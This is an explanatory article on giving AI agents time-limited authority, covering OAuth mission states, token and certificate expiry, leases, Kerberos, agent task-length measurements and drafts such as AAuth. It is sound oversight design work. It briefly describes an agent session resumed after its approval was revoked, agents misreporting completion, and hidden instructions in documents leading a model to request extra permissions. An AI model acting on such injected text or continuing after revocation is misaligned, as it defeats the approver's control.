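# Time-limited authority for AI agents: expiry dates, mission states and the return of control to people

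## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority for a limited time?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to finish a task that a person has set. It acts through tools, which might let it read files, run code, send messages or change entries in a company's accounts. Its authority is what it may do with those tools on someone's behalf. The approver is the person or body that grants this authority and is accountable for granting it. Authority is time-limited when it ends at a known point, usually a date, without anyone having to step in.

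People often give one another authority for a limited time. A locum doctor covers a practice for a month, and a power of attorney for the sale of a house can lapse when the sale goes through. The arrangement needs more care with software, because an agent acts by presenting digital credentials to other computer systems, and those systems normally check whether the credential is valid but not whether anyone still wants the work done.

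### Capability, authority and credentials

Capability is what an agent is able to do. A model that can fill in a journal entry, a bookkeeping record that moves an amount from one account to another, can do so for $50 or $5 million. Authority is the part of that capability the approver has allowed, such as entries of up to $500. A credential is data that a service checks before it carries out a request. An agent with authority but no credential gets an error message, and someone sorts the problem out. If the agent has a working credential but no authority, the service carries out the request without an error message.

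Much of the current design work on agent permissions builds on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give one program access to another without handing over a password. In OAuth an *authorization server* issues credentials once a person has approved. The *access token* is the short-lived credential that the agent sends along with each request. The *resource server* is the service that holds the data, such as an accounting system; it inspects the access token and then does what the agent asked, or refuses. The *refresh token* lasts longer, and the accounting system never sees it. The agent takes it back to the authorization server to collect the next access token, with no need to trouble the person again. (These tokens have nothing to do with the fragments of text that language models process, which go by the same name.)

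### An agent that reconciles invoices

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) works through the example of a finance agent that reconciles a company's third-quarter invoices by checking each one against the accounts and correcting small discrepancies. The paper is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires within six months, and this one expires on 7 January 2027. It shows how such a system could work but isn't evidence that any company runs one.

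A finance manager approves the task on 15 October 2026, and the authority ends at the last second of 31 December, 77 days later. Until then, the agent may read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September and write journal entries of up to $500 each. Its access tokens last 300 seconds. The authorization server may issue tokens at most 200 times, which allows 16 hours and 40 minutes of access if the agent uses them one after another. The $500 limit applies to each entry, and the core proposal does not cap the total, so the agent could write a great many small entries before its authority ends.

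McGuinness extends ordinary OAuth with a lasting record of the approved task, called the *mission*. The authorization server checks this record before it issues any token, and issues one only if the mission is in the active state.

### Four clocks

"The agent has until 31 December" and "the agent's access lasts five minutes" are both true here, because several time limits apply at once. The draft doesn't limit how long the program itself may run, so suppose the company's IT staff stop each run after two hours.

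| Clock | What ends when it runs out | Who sets it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running-time limit | One run of the program | Whoever operates the software | Two hours (assumed) |
| Token lifetime | One access token | The authorization server | 300 seconds |
| End date of the task | The authority for this task | The agent's software proposes it, the approver accepts it | 31 December 2026 |
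| Approval period | The approver's consent | The approver, or a change in the facts behind the approval | No fixed length |

Stopping a program is a poor way to take away its permission. When the two-hour limit stops the program, the refresh token stays in storage, 31 December is still weeks away, and the manager still wants the invoices done. Anyone who restarts the program the next evening gives it full access again.

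If an agent uses five-minute access tokens, its token expires 24 times in a two-hour run. Each time, the agent's software uses a refresh token to get a new one, and nobody notices. Cutting token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes reduces what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but the agent may still work for as long as before.

The end date can arrive when nothing has gone wrong. At midnight on 31 December, the agent may be halfway through a batch, and the manager would give it another week if anyone could reach her. In McGuinness's design, the agent still loses access, because the authorization server may not issue a token that expires later than the mission. In an ordinary OAuth installation, the more likely problem is that the date is only in an email or a project plan, where no software reads it, so the refresh token may still work on 2 January.

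Approval is the hardest time limit to see because it seldom has a stated end. The manager may withdraw her approval on 3 November because she has found duplicate supplier records. Her reasons for giving it in October may also no longer hold if she moves to another department or the auditors close the quarter early. None of these events by itself stops a program, shortens a token's lifetime or changes an expiry date.

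### Access that outlasts its reason

Suppose the agent matches the last invoice on 20 November. The request that the manager approved can include success criteria, and McGuinness's example has one: "All Q3 invoices reconciled." These criteria are for the approver and later auditors to read, and McGuinness forbids the authorization server to use them in deciding whether to grant authority. The rule makes sense because free text is a bad trigger for a security decision, but it also means that finishing the work doesn't end the agent's authority. Unless someone revokes the mission, or the company adds an optional "complete" step from a companion draft, the agent can keep getting tokens for another 41 days and use them to write entries into accounts that need no more correcting.

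There is also a gap between the manager withdrawing authority and the agent losing access, and its length depends on where she withdraws it. If she tells a colleague or closes a ticket in the company's task tracker, ordinary OAuth doesn't connect her decision to the agent's tokens. OAuth does let someone cancel a refresh token, but a person has to remember that the token exists and know which task it belongs to. With a mission record, she or an administrator can revoke the task itself. If the revocation reaches the authorization server at 10:00, the agent gets no further tokens. An access token issued at 09:59 still works until 10:04, because the accounting system can check each request using the token alone, without calling the authorization server. McGuinness accepts this overlap and limits it to one token lifetime. Five minutes is much better than eight weeks, but the five minutes start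 when the revocation arrives, not when the manager changes her mind. This argument is based on how OAuth works rather than on a count of incidents.

### How long do agents work without a person?

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They measure how hard a task an agent can manage, in human hours, though readers often mistake them for running times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR says this is not the length of time that agents can act autonomously,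 and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

When the measure first appeared, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that models are weaker where the work calls for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra and other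 recent models at about one human working week. This figure is second-hand but fits the trend.

An agent that can complete a week-long programming task may not be able to complete a week of bookkeeping. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to navigate a screen by sight, so a finance agent that has to click through an accounting package may manage far less than one that writes code. Ordinary office work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four human hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those worth four to eight hours, up from 13%. These are the company's own figures, and some of the rise may come from changes in what its researchers choose to delegate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's site,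 uses an 80% success threshold and estimates horizons of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. METR usually uses a 50% threshold, which explains part of the gap between these estimates and a working week, though METR's own 80% horizons are hours long.

The most careful study of elapsed time is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours at that time, but Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. METR's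 horizon is based on how long tasks take people and comes from tests without interruptions, while a turn measures the agent's elapsed time with a person available to step in.

The study is limited to interactive sessions with one company's coding product, and a turn that ends in a question may be part of a job that lasts all day. It does show that users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Newer users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so many of them were evidently still watching. This matters because someone who has not been watching will find it harder to take over.

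Later figures point to much more machine time. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents at OpenAI now work 5.7 "agent workdays" (eight hours of continuous AI work each) per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is nearly 46 hours of agent work per researcher per day, which is possible only because agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least sixteen. We cannot tell from this total how long any single agent worked without hearing from a person.

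These numbers allow a rough estimate for the invoice agent. Suppose the reconciliation would take a bookkeeper a 40-hour week, and that the agent can do it at all, which the evidence from software does not guarantee. At four times human speed, the agent needs about ten hours, well within its 200 tokens. Unless late invoices keep arriving, it will then spend most of its 77 days with access to the accounts and no work to do.

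## Why let authority expire instead of waiting for someone to revoke it?

Revocation works only if someone notices that the agent should stop, someone with the power to stop it decides to, and the decision reaches the systems that accept its credentials. In the invoice example, the agent keeps its access if the manager takes a week to find the duplicate supplier records, if she finds them at once but assumes that a colleague in IT is dealing with the agent, or if the colleague cancels the agent's credential but the message never reaches the accounting system.

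The manager sets the expiry date, 31 December, when she approves the task. From then on the systems need only a working clock, so the authority ends even if she falls ill or the network fails. Security engineers call this a fail-safe default, meaning that permission is denied when there is no instruction either way. The drawback is that someone has to act for useful work to continue, so the case for expiry depends on whether it is worse for an agent to stop too early or to carry on too long.

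### Leases on shared files

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s. A workstation that keeps its own copy of a file works faster than one that fetches the file from a central server each time, but the copy goes out of date when someone changes the original. The server can be designed to check with every workstation before a change, but if one has crashed, the server must either wait for a reply, perhaps forever, or go ahead and leave that workstation with an old copy.

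In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) describe a lease as giving its holder certain rights for a fixed period. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. During that time, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and the server needs the workstation's consent to change the file. If the workstation doesn't respond, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. Gray and Cheriton call this "the ability to draw conclusions after a passage of time", because the server doesn't have to determine whether the workstation crashed or a cable came loose.

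"Leases: An Efficient Fault-Tolerant Mechanism for Distributed File Cache Consistency" compares its method with the Andrew file system, whose leases in effect never ended. Andrew's server revoked a workstation's copy of a file by notifying it of a change, but if it couldn't reach the workstation, it let the change go ahead anyway. The workstation could then use an old copy without knowing it, so Andrew's designers added a timer that made each workstation check in every ten minutes in case revocation had failed.

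Short leases turned out to add little traffic to the server. Without a lease, a workstation must check with the server every time it reads a file. If it makes *R* reads a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, one check covers 1 + *Rt* reads, so the number of checks falls to 1/(1 + *Rt*) of the original. Gray and Cheriton recorded 0.864 reads a second while a workstation recompiled a large program. At that rate, a ten-second lease cuts the checks to about 10%, and a thirty-second lease to about 4%. Checks made up 30% of the server's traffic without leases. With ten-second leases, total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. The recording came from a single workstation, and Gray and Cheriton admitted that they had little experience of leases in everyday use.

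The method depends on reasonably accurate clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server, whereas a fast clock only causes extra checks. A holder can also stall and then act after its lease has ended, which requires a separate defense.

### Kerberos and the stolen ticket

Kerberos, the login system that MIT developed for its campus network, put time limits on credentials. A user types a password once and receives *tickets*, which prove her identity to services such as mail servers and printers. MIT's *Designing an Authentication System*, a dialogue written in 1988 to explain the design, describes a user who leaves her tickets on a workstation. One character suggests a program that destroys tickets after each session. The other replies that nobody can count on users to run it, and that a thief may already have copied the tickets from the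 network. They agree to stamp each ticket with its time of issue and a lifespan of eight hours, about the length of a working session.

The first character then points out that if the user logs out after two hours, the thief still has six hours to go through the user's files. Single-use tickets would solve this, but she calls them clumsy, because every request would need a new one. The two end up keeping the eight-hour limit and adding a second proof to protect the ticket until it expires. The proof works only once, lasts a couple of minutes and shows that the sender is the ticket's owner.

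Long jobs make a ticket's lifetime harder to choose. A ticket that lasts for days gives a thief days to use it, but a program that keeps requesting short tickets from scratch needs constant access to the user's secret key, which is even riskier. *RFC 4120* (Neuman, 2005), the standard for Kerberos version 5, describes a renewable ticket with two expiry times. The program must renew the ticket before the first, and no renewal can extend it past the second. At each renewal, the Kerberos server can check a list of stolen tickets and refuse to renew any on it.

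McGuinness's design for agents has the same structure, with 300-second tokens inside a mission that ends on 31 December. A company that issues five-minute tokens, renews them automatically and sets no end date still relies on revocation.

### The web moves to shorter certificates

The web is now making the same change on a large scale. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file issued by an organization called a certificate authority that ties the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. Someone who steals the key can pose as the bank until the certificate expires or browsers start rejecting it.

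A browser can find out that a certificate has been revoked by checking a published list or by asking the certificate authority during the connection, using a protocol called OCSP. Certificate authorities and browser makers agree their rules in the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains why neither method works well enough. Live checks slow pages down and sometimes time out. Revocation also requires several parties to act, and the forum admits that authorities do not consistently revoke certificates on time, even when everyone knows which ones must be revoked. The forum calls validity periods "incredibly reliable" by comparison, because each browser enforces them itself.

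The forum had already made OCSP optional in August 2023, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its own OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each live check revealed to the authority which website someone was visiting. Let's Encrypt still publishes revocation lists.

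In April 2025 the forum voted to shorten certificates in stages. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted in favor and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* sets out the dates:

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Certificates needed per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| 15 March 2026 to 14 March 2027 | 200 days | 1.8 |
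| 15 March 2027 to 14 March 2029 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The forum's first rules allowed certificates to last five years. The limit is now 200 days, and DigiCert's *End of 397-day public TLS/SSL certificates* records that the company stopped issuing longer-lived certificates on 24 February 2026.

Let's Encrypt has gone further with an optional certificate that lasts 160 hours, a little over six days. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that revocation is so unreliable that a stolen key can remain useful until the certificate expires, as much as 90 days later. Let's Encrypt leaves the addresses for revocation checks out of its six-day certificates, so they rely on expiry alone. Few sites use them so far. The vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime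 Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026.

Web certificates are an imperfect guide to agents. Before issuing a new certificate, a certificate authority needs evidence that the applicant controls the web address, and the new rules will eventually stop it from reusing evidence more than 10 days old. A computer can run that check, but it has no comparable way to test whether a finance manager still wants an agent to reconcile her invoices. Automatic renewal is therefore much weaker evidence that an agent still has authority than that someone still controls a web address.

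### What a shorter token buys

Suppose an agent holds one access token at a time and, as in McGuinness's design, its current token keeps working after a revocation until it expires. A 300-second token works for another 300 seconds if the revocation comes just after a renewal, but for almost no time if it comes just before the next one. If the revocation is equally likely to come at any moment between renewals, the token works for another 150 seconds on average.

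In general, a token that lasts *L* seconds allows at most *L* seconds of access after revocation, and *L*/2 on average. An agent that makes two writes a second can make up to 2*L* writes in that time. *N* agents need *N*/*L* renewals a second.

| Token lifetime | Longest access after revocation | Average access | Most writes, at two a second | Renewals per agent per day | Renewals per second for 10,000 agents |
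|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 s | 1,800 s | 7,200 | 24 | 2.8 |
| 5 minutes | 300 s | 150 s | 600 | 288 | 33 |
| 1 minute | 60 s | 30 s | 120 | 1,440 | 167 |

Shortening the token lifetime from five minutes to one cuts the exposure to a fifth but requires five times as many renewals. Let's Encrypt had to plan for a similar increase, warning that it might need to issue 20 times as many certificates (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt*, 2024). The invoice mission's 200-token limit would also need to be raised, since 200 one-minute tokens cover only three hours and 20 minutes.

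The bigger drawback of one-minute tokens is probably that every agent depends on the authorization server from minute to minute. If the server goes down for two minutes, about 40% of agents with 300-second tokens will need a new one during the outage and fail to get it, as will all agents with 60-second tokens. Agents can renew early to give themselves more time, an option Gray and Cheriton considered for leases. They pointed out that early renewal adds load, and that an idle machine keeps renewing leases for files it isn't using. An invoice agent with no invoices left would likewise keep renewing its token.

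Very short lifetimes also need accurate clocks. Neuman describes Kerberos installations that typically allow clocks to differ by about five minutes. If a service allowed for this by accepting tokens for five minutes after they expired, a one-minute token would last six minutes.

All these figures count from the moment of revocation, and the delay before it will often be much longer. If the manager takes an hour to notice a fault, the agent can make 7,200 writes before she revokes its access. Switching from five-minute to one-minute tokens then reduces the worst case from 65 minutes to 61. Shortening tokens from an hour to five minutes makes sense, but below that, a company will usually gain more by noticing problems sooner or choosing an earlier end date.

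### Damage inside the window

The invoice agent may write entries of up to $500. If its token stays valid for five minutes after the manager revokes the mission, it could make 600 writes in that time and put $300,000 of wrong entries into the accounts. One-minute tokens would reduce that to $60,000, which is still a large error.

A limit on the total works better here. If the manager allows $10,000 of corrections altogether, the agent reaches the limit after 20 full-size entries, or ten seconds at two writes a second, even if nobody notices a problem. But a limit on the total has no end date, so an agent that has used $4,000 by November could use the other $6,000 in March. The manager needs both a total limit and an expiry date, along with a restriction on which accounts the agent can access. Some single actions, such as deleting the ledger, do all their damage at once. No practical token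 lifetime is short enough to prevent that, so the agent shouldn't have standing permission for those actions.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes a rule that combines limits on time and scope. When a person delegates to an agent and that agent delegates to another, the last agent has only the unexpired permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has. Tallam has built and measured the core of the software that makes these decisions, but has not tested the full system on a benchmark of live agents.

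### When expiry causes the failure

Expiry can also stop a working service that nobody had decided to stop. In December 2018, millions of O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day. Ericsson, which supplied the network software, identified an expired certificate in that software as the main cause. In February 2020, Microsoft Teams went down for a few hours because Microsoft had let an authentication certificate expire.

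Shorter lifetimes create more chances for this kind of mistake unless software handles the renewals. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days in 2015 to encourage automation while still leaving enough time for people to renew by hand. At 47 days, manual renewal becomes a regular chore. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, abstained from the 2025 vote and called the cut from 100 days to 47 too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* reproduces TWCA's warning that some sites without automation might give up encrypted connections. People could also get around a strict limit on agents, for example by asking for a year of authority when they need a week.

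These failures do damage, but people notice them quickly. When a phone network stops, customers complain within minutes, whereas a forgotten permission can sit unused for months until someone misuses it. For invoices, I would rather the work stopped overnight, as long as it can resume in the morning. The case for stopping is weaker for a phone network or a hospital system, where an abrupt stop can do more harm than a few extra days on an old approval. End dates for these systems need advance warnings and someone on duty who can extend them.

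### Approving one step at a time

A stricter approach gives the agent almost no lasting authority. The agent proposes a journal entry, a person approves it, and the authorization server issues a credential that works only for that entry. If the manager stops approving entries, the agent stops writing them, and there is no standing permission for anyone to revoke. Unused approvals still need a short expiry, or the agent could accumulate them.

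Requiring the manager to approve every entry resembles what Gray and Cheriton call a lease with a term of zero, where a workstation checks with the server before every read. A computer can answer those checks in milliseconds, but a person is much slower. If the manager spends ten seconds on each entry, she will need 100 minutes to approve the 600 entries that the agent could write in five. The agent has to wait while she is asleep, and after a few hundred entries she may stop reading them properly. Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without approving each step suggests that many people think step-by-step approval takes too much time and attention for routine work.

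Step-by-step approval is worth ten seconds of someone's attention when an agent is about to make a large payment, send a message to a customer or delete a database. It also suits regulated work, where one unauthorized action can bring a penalty, and the first weeks with a new agent, when people don't yet know how it behaves. A company can use it for some actions and not others. The manager could let the agent read invoices and make small corrections until 31 December, within a total limit, and approve anything larger herself.

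## Which states can a mission pass through, and who may change them?

Ordinary OAuth doesn't record the task that the finance manager approved. Neither does Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets a company ask for very detailed permissions. McGuinness points out in *Mission-Bound OAuth Profile* that two tokens that a server issues ten minutes apart for the same task share no reference to that task, so nobody can suspend, complete or replace it. The mission record is meant to fill this gap.

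In July 2026, McGuinness published the draft that defines the record. It is an individual submission, which anyone may post, and no working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has adopted it. He lists "Standards Track" on the first page as the status he hopes the draft will reach. Version 00 is the only numbered version so far.

### From a task to a record

The agent's software first sends the authorization server a structured description of the task. The description must include a goal in plain language, the services the agent needs and an end date. It may also include limits, success criteria, a token cap and the exact permissions requested. The software sends the description straight to the server because a request that passes through the user's browser is easier to tamper with. The server must still treat it as a proposal from an untrusted party.

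The server next works out which permissions the task needs. In the invoice example, it turns the goal "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500" into two permissions, one to read third-quarter invoices and one to write small journal entries. The same format works for tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to software. For these tools, the permission names the tool server and the tools on it that the agent may use.

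McGuinness leaves this translation to each company, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same goal, but he wants each server to be consistent. If the agent's software proposes exact permissions and the server only trims them, the same proposal under the same version of the company's policy must always give the same result. A server that uses a language model to derive permissions from free text can't guarantee this, so it should disclose this and keep its inputs for later review.

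The server then checks the manager's identity and shows her the resulting permissions, with the goal and end date as context. An approval screen that shows only the goal breaks the rules, because the goal grants nothing and the permissions may not match it. The screen must also keep the agent's wording visibly separate from the permissions, so that a cleverly written goal can't be mistaken for a permission. If an administrator approves a task for someone else, the screen must identify that person, whom McGuinness calls the subject. The record holds only one accountable approver, so a company that wants two signatures must collect the second elsewhere.

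When the manager approves, the server creates the mission record. It contains the task description, the permissions, the approver, the subject, the agent, the policy version and the dates. Nobody can change anything in it afterwards except the mission's state. If the agent needs more access, someone has to approve a new mission. The manager would also need a new mission to lower the limit from $500 to $200.

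The server also computes two *hashes*, one of the task description and one of the permissions. A hash is a short code derived from a text, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the text. Every access token carries the permissions hash, so an auditor with the full list of permissions can check that it is the list the manager approved.

### The three core states

| State | How a mission enters it | May the server issue tokens? | What can follow |
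|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The approver consents | Yes | Revoked or expired |
| Revoked | Someone entitled to do so ends it early | No | Nothing |
| Expired | The end date passes | No | Nothing |

The rule that tokens are issued only for an active mission also applies when the agent refreshes an old token or exchanges one token for another. The authorization server has to check the mission's state and issue the token as a single step. Otherwise it could find the mission active, record the manager's revocation a few milliseconds later, and still issue the token.

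The optional cap on tokens, 200 in the invoice example, applies at the same point. Each successful request counts once, even if the server returns both an access token and a refresh token. Refused requests don't count. Tokens that another organization's server issues under the mission don't count either, because the first server can't detect them.

Reaching the cap doesn't change the state. If the agent collects its 200th token on 1 November, it can't get any more, but the recorded state will remain "active" until 31 December. Anyone who uses the state to find out which agents are still working would get the wrong answer.

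Other drafts may add states, and older software won't recognize them. McGuinness therefore requires every program that reads the state to treat any value except the exact word "active" as a stop, the same fail-safe default that makes expiry attractive. For example, an accounting system that checks mission states but doesn't recognize "suspended" will still stop relying on a suspended mission.

A company that wants an agent to finish the entries it has started but not begin new ones can't add a winding-down state for this, because only an active mission may produce tokens. It would have to approve a second, narrower mission for the leftover work.

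### Who may change the state

McGuinness's earlier architecture proposal had five mission states: active, suspended, completed, revoked and expired. He left "suspended" and "completed" out of the July draft and moved them to an optional companion. The table shows who can make each state change.

| Who or what | In the core draft | What the fuller model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Activates or revokes the mission | Can suspend and resume it |
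| Subject | Revokes it | Nothing further |
| Administrator | Revokes it | Can suspend, resume or complete it |
| Clock | Makes it expire | Nothing further |
| Business event | Can trigger revocation if company policy says so | Is an explicit reason to end it |

To revoke a mission, a person needs only its identifier and the right to revoke it. The manager can stop the agent without having seen a token, and an administrator can stop it if the manager has left the company. But someone has to revoke the mission when she leaves, unless the company has connected its staff records to the authorization server.

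The server refuses tokens in all four inactive states, so the two extra states make a difference to people but not to the agent. McGuinness describes an agent that posts corrections for a purchasing program. The company then puts the program on hold for a legal review of the vendor. With only three states, the manager can either leave the agent running or revoke the mission, and she would need a fresh approval if she wanted it back the next week. Suspension lets her pause the mission instead. The pause doesn't extend the mission, because the end date is part of the fixed record. If the review runs from 1 December to 10 January, the mission expires before the review ends.

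The "completed" state is mostly useful for record-keeping. It suggests to an auditor that the work simply finished, whereas a revoked mission may make them wonder what went wrong.

Business events are appealing triggers because they are often the real reason for a mission to end, as when auditors close the quarter or a security team resolves the incident an agent was investigating. But the company then has to trust whoever can report these events. A false report that the quarter has closed would only stop the agent for a while, but a false report that it has reopened could restore the agent's access to the accounts. It would be sensible to let events suspend a mission automatically but require a person to resume it.

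### Authority and progress

Several protocols for giving work to agents already have task states, which a company might use in place of mission states. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. Its tasks can be submitted, working, waiting for input, waiting for authorization, completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and there is also a placeholder for an unknown state. MCP gained tasks as an experimental feature in November 2025, and their five states are working, waiting for input, completed, failed and canceled.

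These states describe how far the work has got. They can easily differ from the state of the authority:

| What happens | State of the work | State of the authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is matching invoices in October | Working | Active |
| The manager withdraws her approval during a batch | Working | Revoked |
| The agent matches the last invoice on 20 November | Completed | Active |
| The agent crashes on 5 December and can't continue | Failed | Active |

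A2A's "waiting for authorization" state comes closest to a state of authority, but it means an agent needs a credential before it can continue. It doesn't show who approved the task or whether that person still approves. An MCP task can also have a time limit, which sets how long a server keeps the task and its result.

In both protocols, the side that does the work reports the state. If a company ended missions only when the agent reported "completed", the agent would keep its access until it did. It might crash before reporting, or spend weeks on one invoice that will never match. Checking for further discrepancies is also part of the job, so the agent could keep finding more to do without breaking a rule.

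The agent could also report success too early. It would then lose its access with the accounts only partly corrected, and the manager could approve another mission. Because such a mistake only delays the work, it makes sense to let an agent's report end its authority. There is much less reason to treat the report as proof that the work is right, or to treat silence as a reason to continue. To check the work, the company could have the accounting system count the unmatched invoices and ask the manager to look at the result.

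OAuth already lets an agent hand back authority by asking the authorization server to cancel the agent's refresh token. McGuinness allows a company to treat this as revoking the whole mission, as long as the company documents that choice. The agent can then give up its authority early but cannot extend it.

### A session can outlive its approval

Agents that work for hours need to be able to resume after a crash or after someone closes a laptop. The software that runs an agent therefore saves its conversation, files, list of remaining steps and often its credentials. This saved state is called a session.

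McGuinness gives an invented example of how this goes wrong. A company approves a coding agent to add a new login method before a release. After an hour's work, the agent proposes a code change. A reviewer then finds a risky database migration, freezes the code and revokes the approval in the company's governance system, but the revocation never reaches the software running the agent. The next morning, that software finds the files and the list of steps intact and restarts the agent, which updates its proposal. The successful restart shows only that the files were still there, not that the agent still had approval.

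People who logged out and went home usually stopped working, so nobody had to record separately whether they still had permission to continue. But an agent may be halfway through a task when its manager goes on holiday, and it will keep going unless something stops it.

Sessions are harder to control than tokens because engineers design them to keep the agent working without interruption. When a token expires, the agent has to return to the authorization server, which creates a chance to refuse further access.

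A mission record would help in the coding example if the reviewer revoked the mission itself, because the server would refuse the agent's next request for a token. But the agent may not need a token for some time, because it can edit files on its own machine, use a password saved in the session, or call a service that doesn't use the company's OAuth system. McGuinness wants the software to check the mission every time it restores a session, before the agent takes its next step. If the mission has ended, the software should cancel the remaining steps and keep the files so a person can look at them.

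### Missions in AAuth

*AAuth Protocol* (2026), by Dick Hardt of the identity company Hellō, defines a new protocol instead of adding to OAuth. Each agent signs every request with its own cryptographic key. The person chooses a *person server*, which represents them to other services, approves missions and logs what the agent asks for.

A mission in AAuth contains the agent's name, the time of approval, the approved tools and a written description of the task. Hardt needs only two mission states because most of the control comes from judging individual requests. When the agent asks for something new, the person server compares the request with the mission's purpose, earlier log entries and the person's policy. The person decides by default, but the person server can pass the decision to another server.

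In the August version of the draft, Hardt describes missions as a way to govern decisions that nobody can reduce to fixed rules in advance, and lets either a human or an AI make them. Every token expires, so the server can reconsider with each new one.

Suppose the invoice agent needs to read a supplier's contract to settle a discrepancy, and the contract is in a document store that nobody mentioned in October. Under McGuinness's draft, the authorization server refuses, and the manager has to approve a new mission. In AAuth, the agent can explain why it needs the contract, and the person server may decide that this fits the task.

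AAuth makes it easier for an agent to change its plans, but the manager knows less about what she has agreed to. Her protection depends on how a person or model interprets a written description weeks later, and the agent itself writes the justification for more access. McGuinness's version will block some reasonable requests, but the manager can read the full list of permissions on the day she approves it. For an agent with write access to company accounts, the fixed list seems safer. AAuth is better suited to research or planning tasks, where the agent mostly reads and nobody can predict what it will need.

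Both designs are still changing. In April 2026, Hardt kept missions in a separate, optional document, *AAuth Mission*, with a "Mission Authority" to approve them. He has since moved missions into the main protocol, where the person server approves them. McGuinness had argued that AAuth left unclear where lasting authority for a task would be held, but withdrew that claim in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*. AAuth, also an individual submission, reached version 11 on 25 September 2026.

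### McGuinness's case against his own design

McGuinness has argued at length that his own idea may be wrong. He was criticizing the earlier, larger architecture, and the July draft addresses some of his objections.

He worries that the authorization server becomes too important. Companies already rely on it for access to their systems, and with missions it would also store approvals, work out permissions and decide which tasks may continue. A slow server would slow down every agent, and if it failed, the company could either let the agents stop or let them carry on without checks. The team that runs the server also tends to know little about the events that should end a mission, such as the auditors closing a quarter early.

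A break-in would also do more damage, because an attacker who controls the mission records could reactivate suspended missions or block revocations, in addition to issuing tokens as they could from an ordinary authorization server. If the attacker rewrote a list of permissions, only someone who had kept an old token could detect the change, using the fingerprint in it.

Turning what someone wants into exact permissions is harder. McGuinness gives the example "Schedule a meeting with the engineering team." This might mean creating a calendar entry and sending an email, but it might also mean reading everyone's calendar, searching the staff directory, booking a room and recording the meeting in a customer database. A language model may interpret the request differently each time, and hidden instructions in a document it has read could lead it to request more permissions.

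The draft's invoice example is only an illustration, but it shows how easy it is to get this wrong:

- The goal is to post adjustments "under $500", while a ceiling of $500.00 also lets through an entry of exactly $500.
- The permission to write entries has no date limit and no link to any invoice. The agent could post a $400 entry that has nothing to do with the third quarter.
- The dates are in Coordinated Universal Time. If invoices carry a time of issue, one issued in Los Angeles at 6 p.m. on 30 September counts as 1 October, and the agent can't read it.

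A busy manager would probably not notice any of these on an approval screen. In the July draft's preferred approach, the agent's software proposes exact permissions, which the server then trims. This makes the translation more predictable, but someone still has to write the proposal, and any mistake in it will be repeated consistently.

McGuinness also doubts that missions fit the way agents work. An agent may start with a three-step plan and discover that it needs seven steps. In his example, a mission covers calendars, email and a customer database, but the agent finds a scheduling tool that also uses document storage. It has to abandon the tool or wait for someone to approve more access. People who get tired of waiting may ask for very broad permissions at the start, which leaves the mission with few limits.

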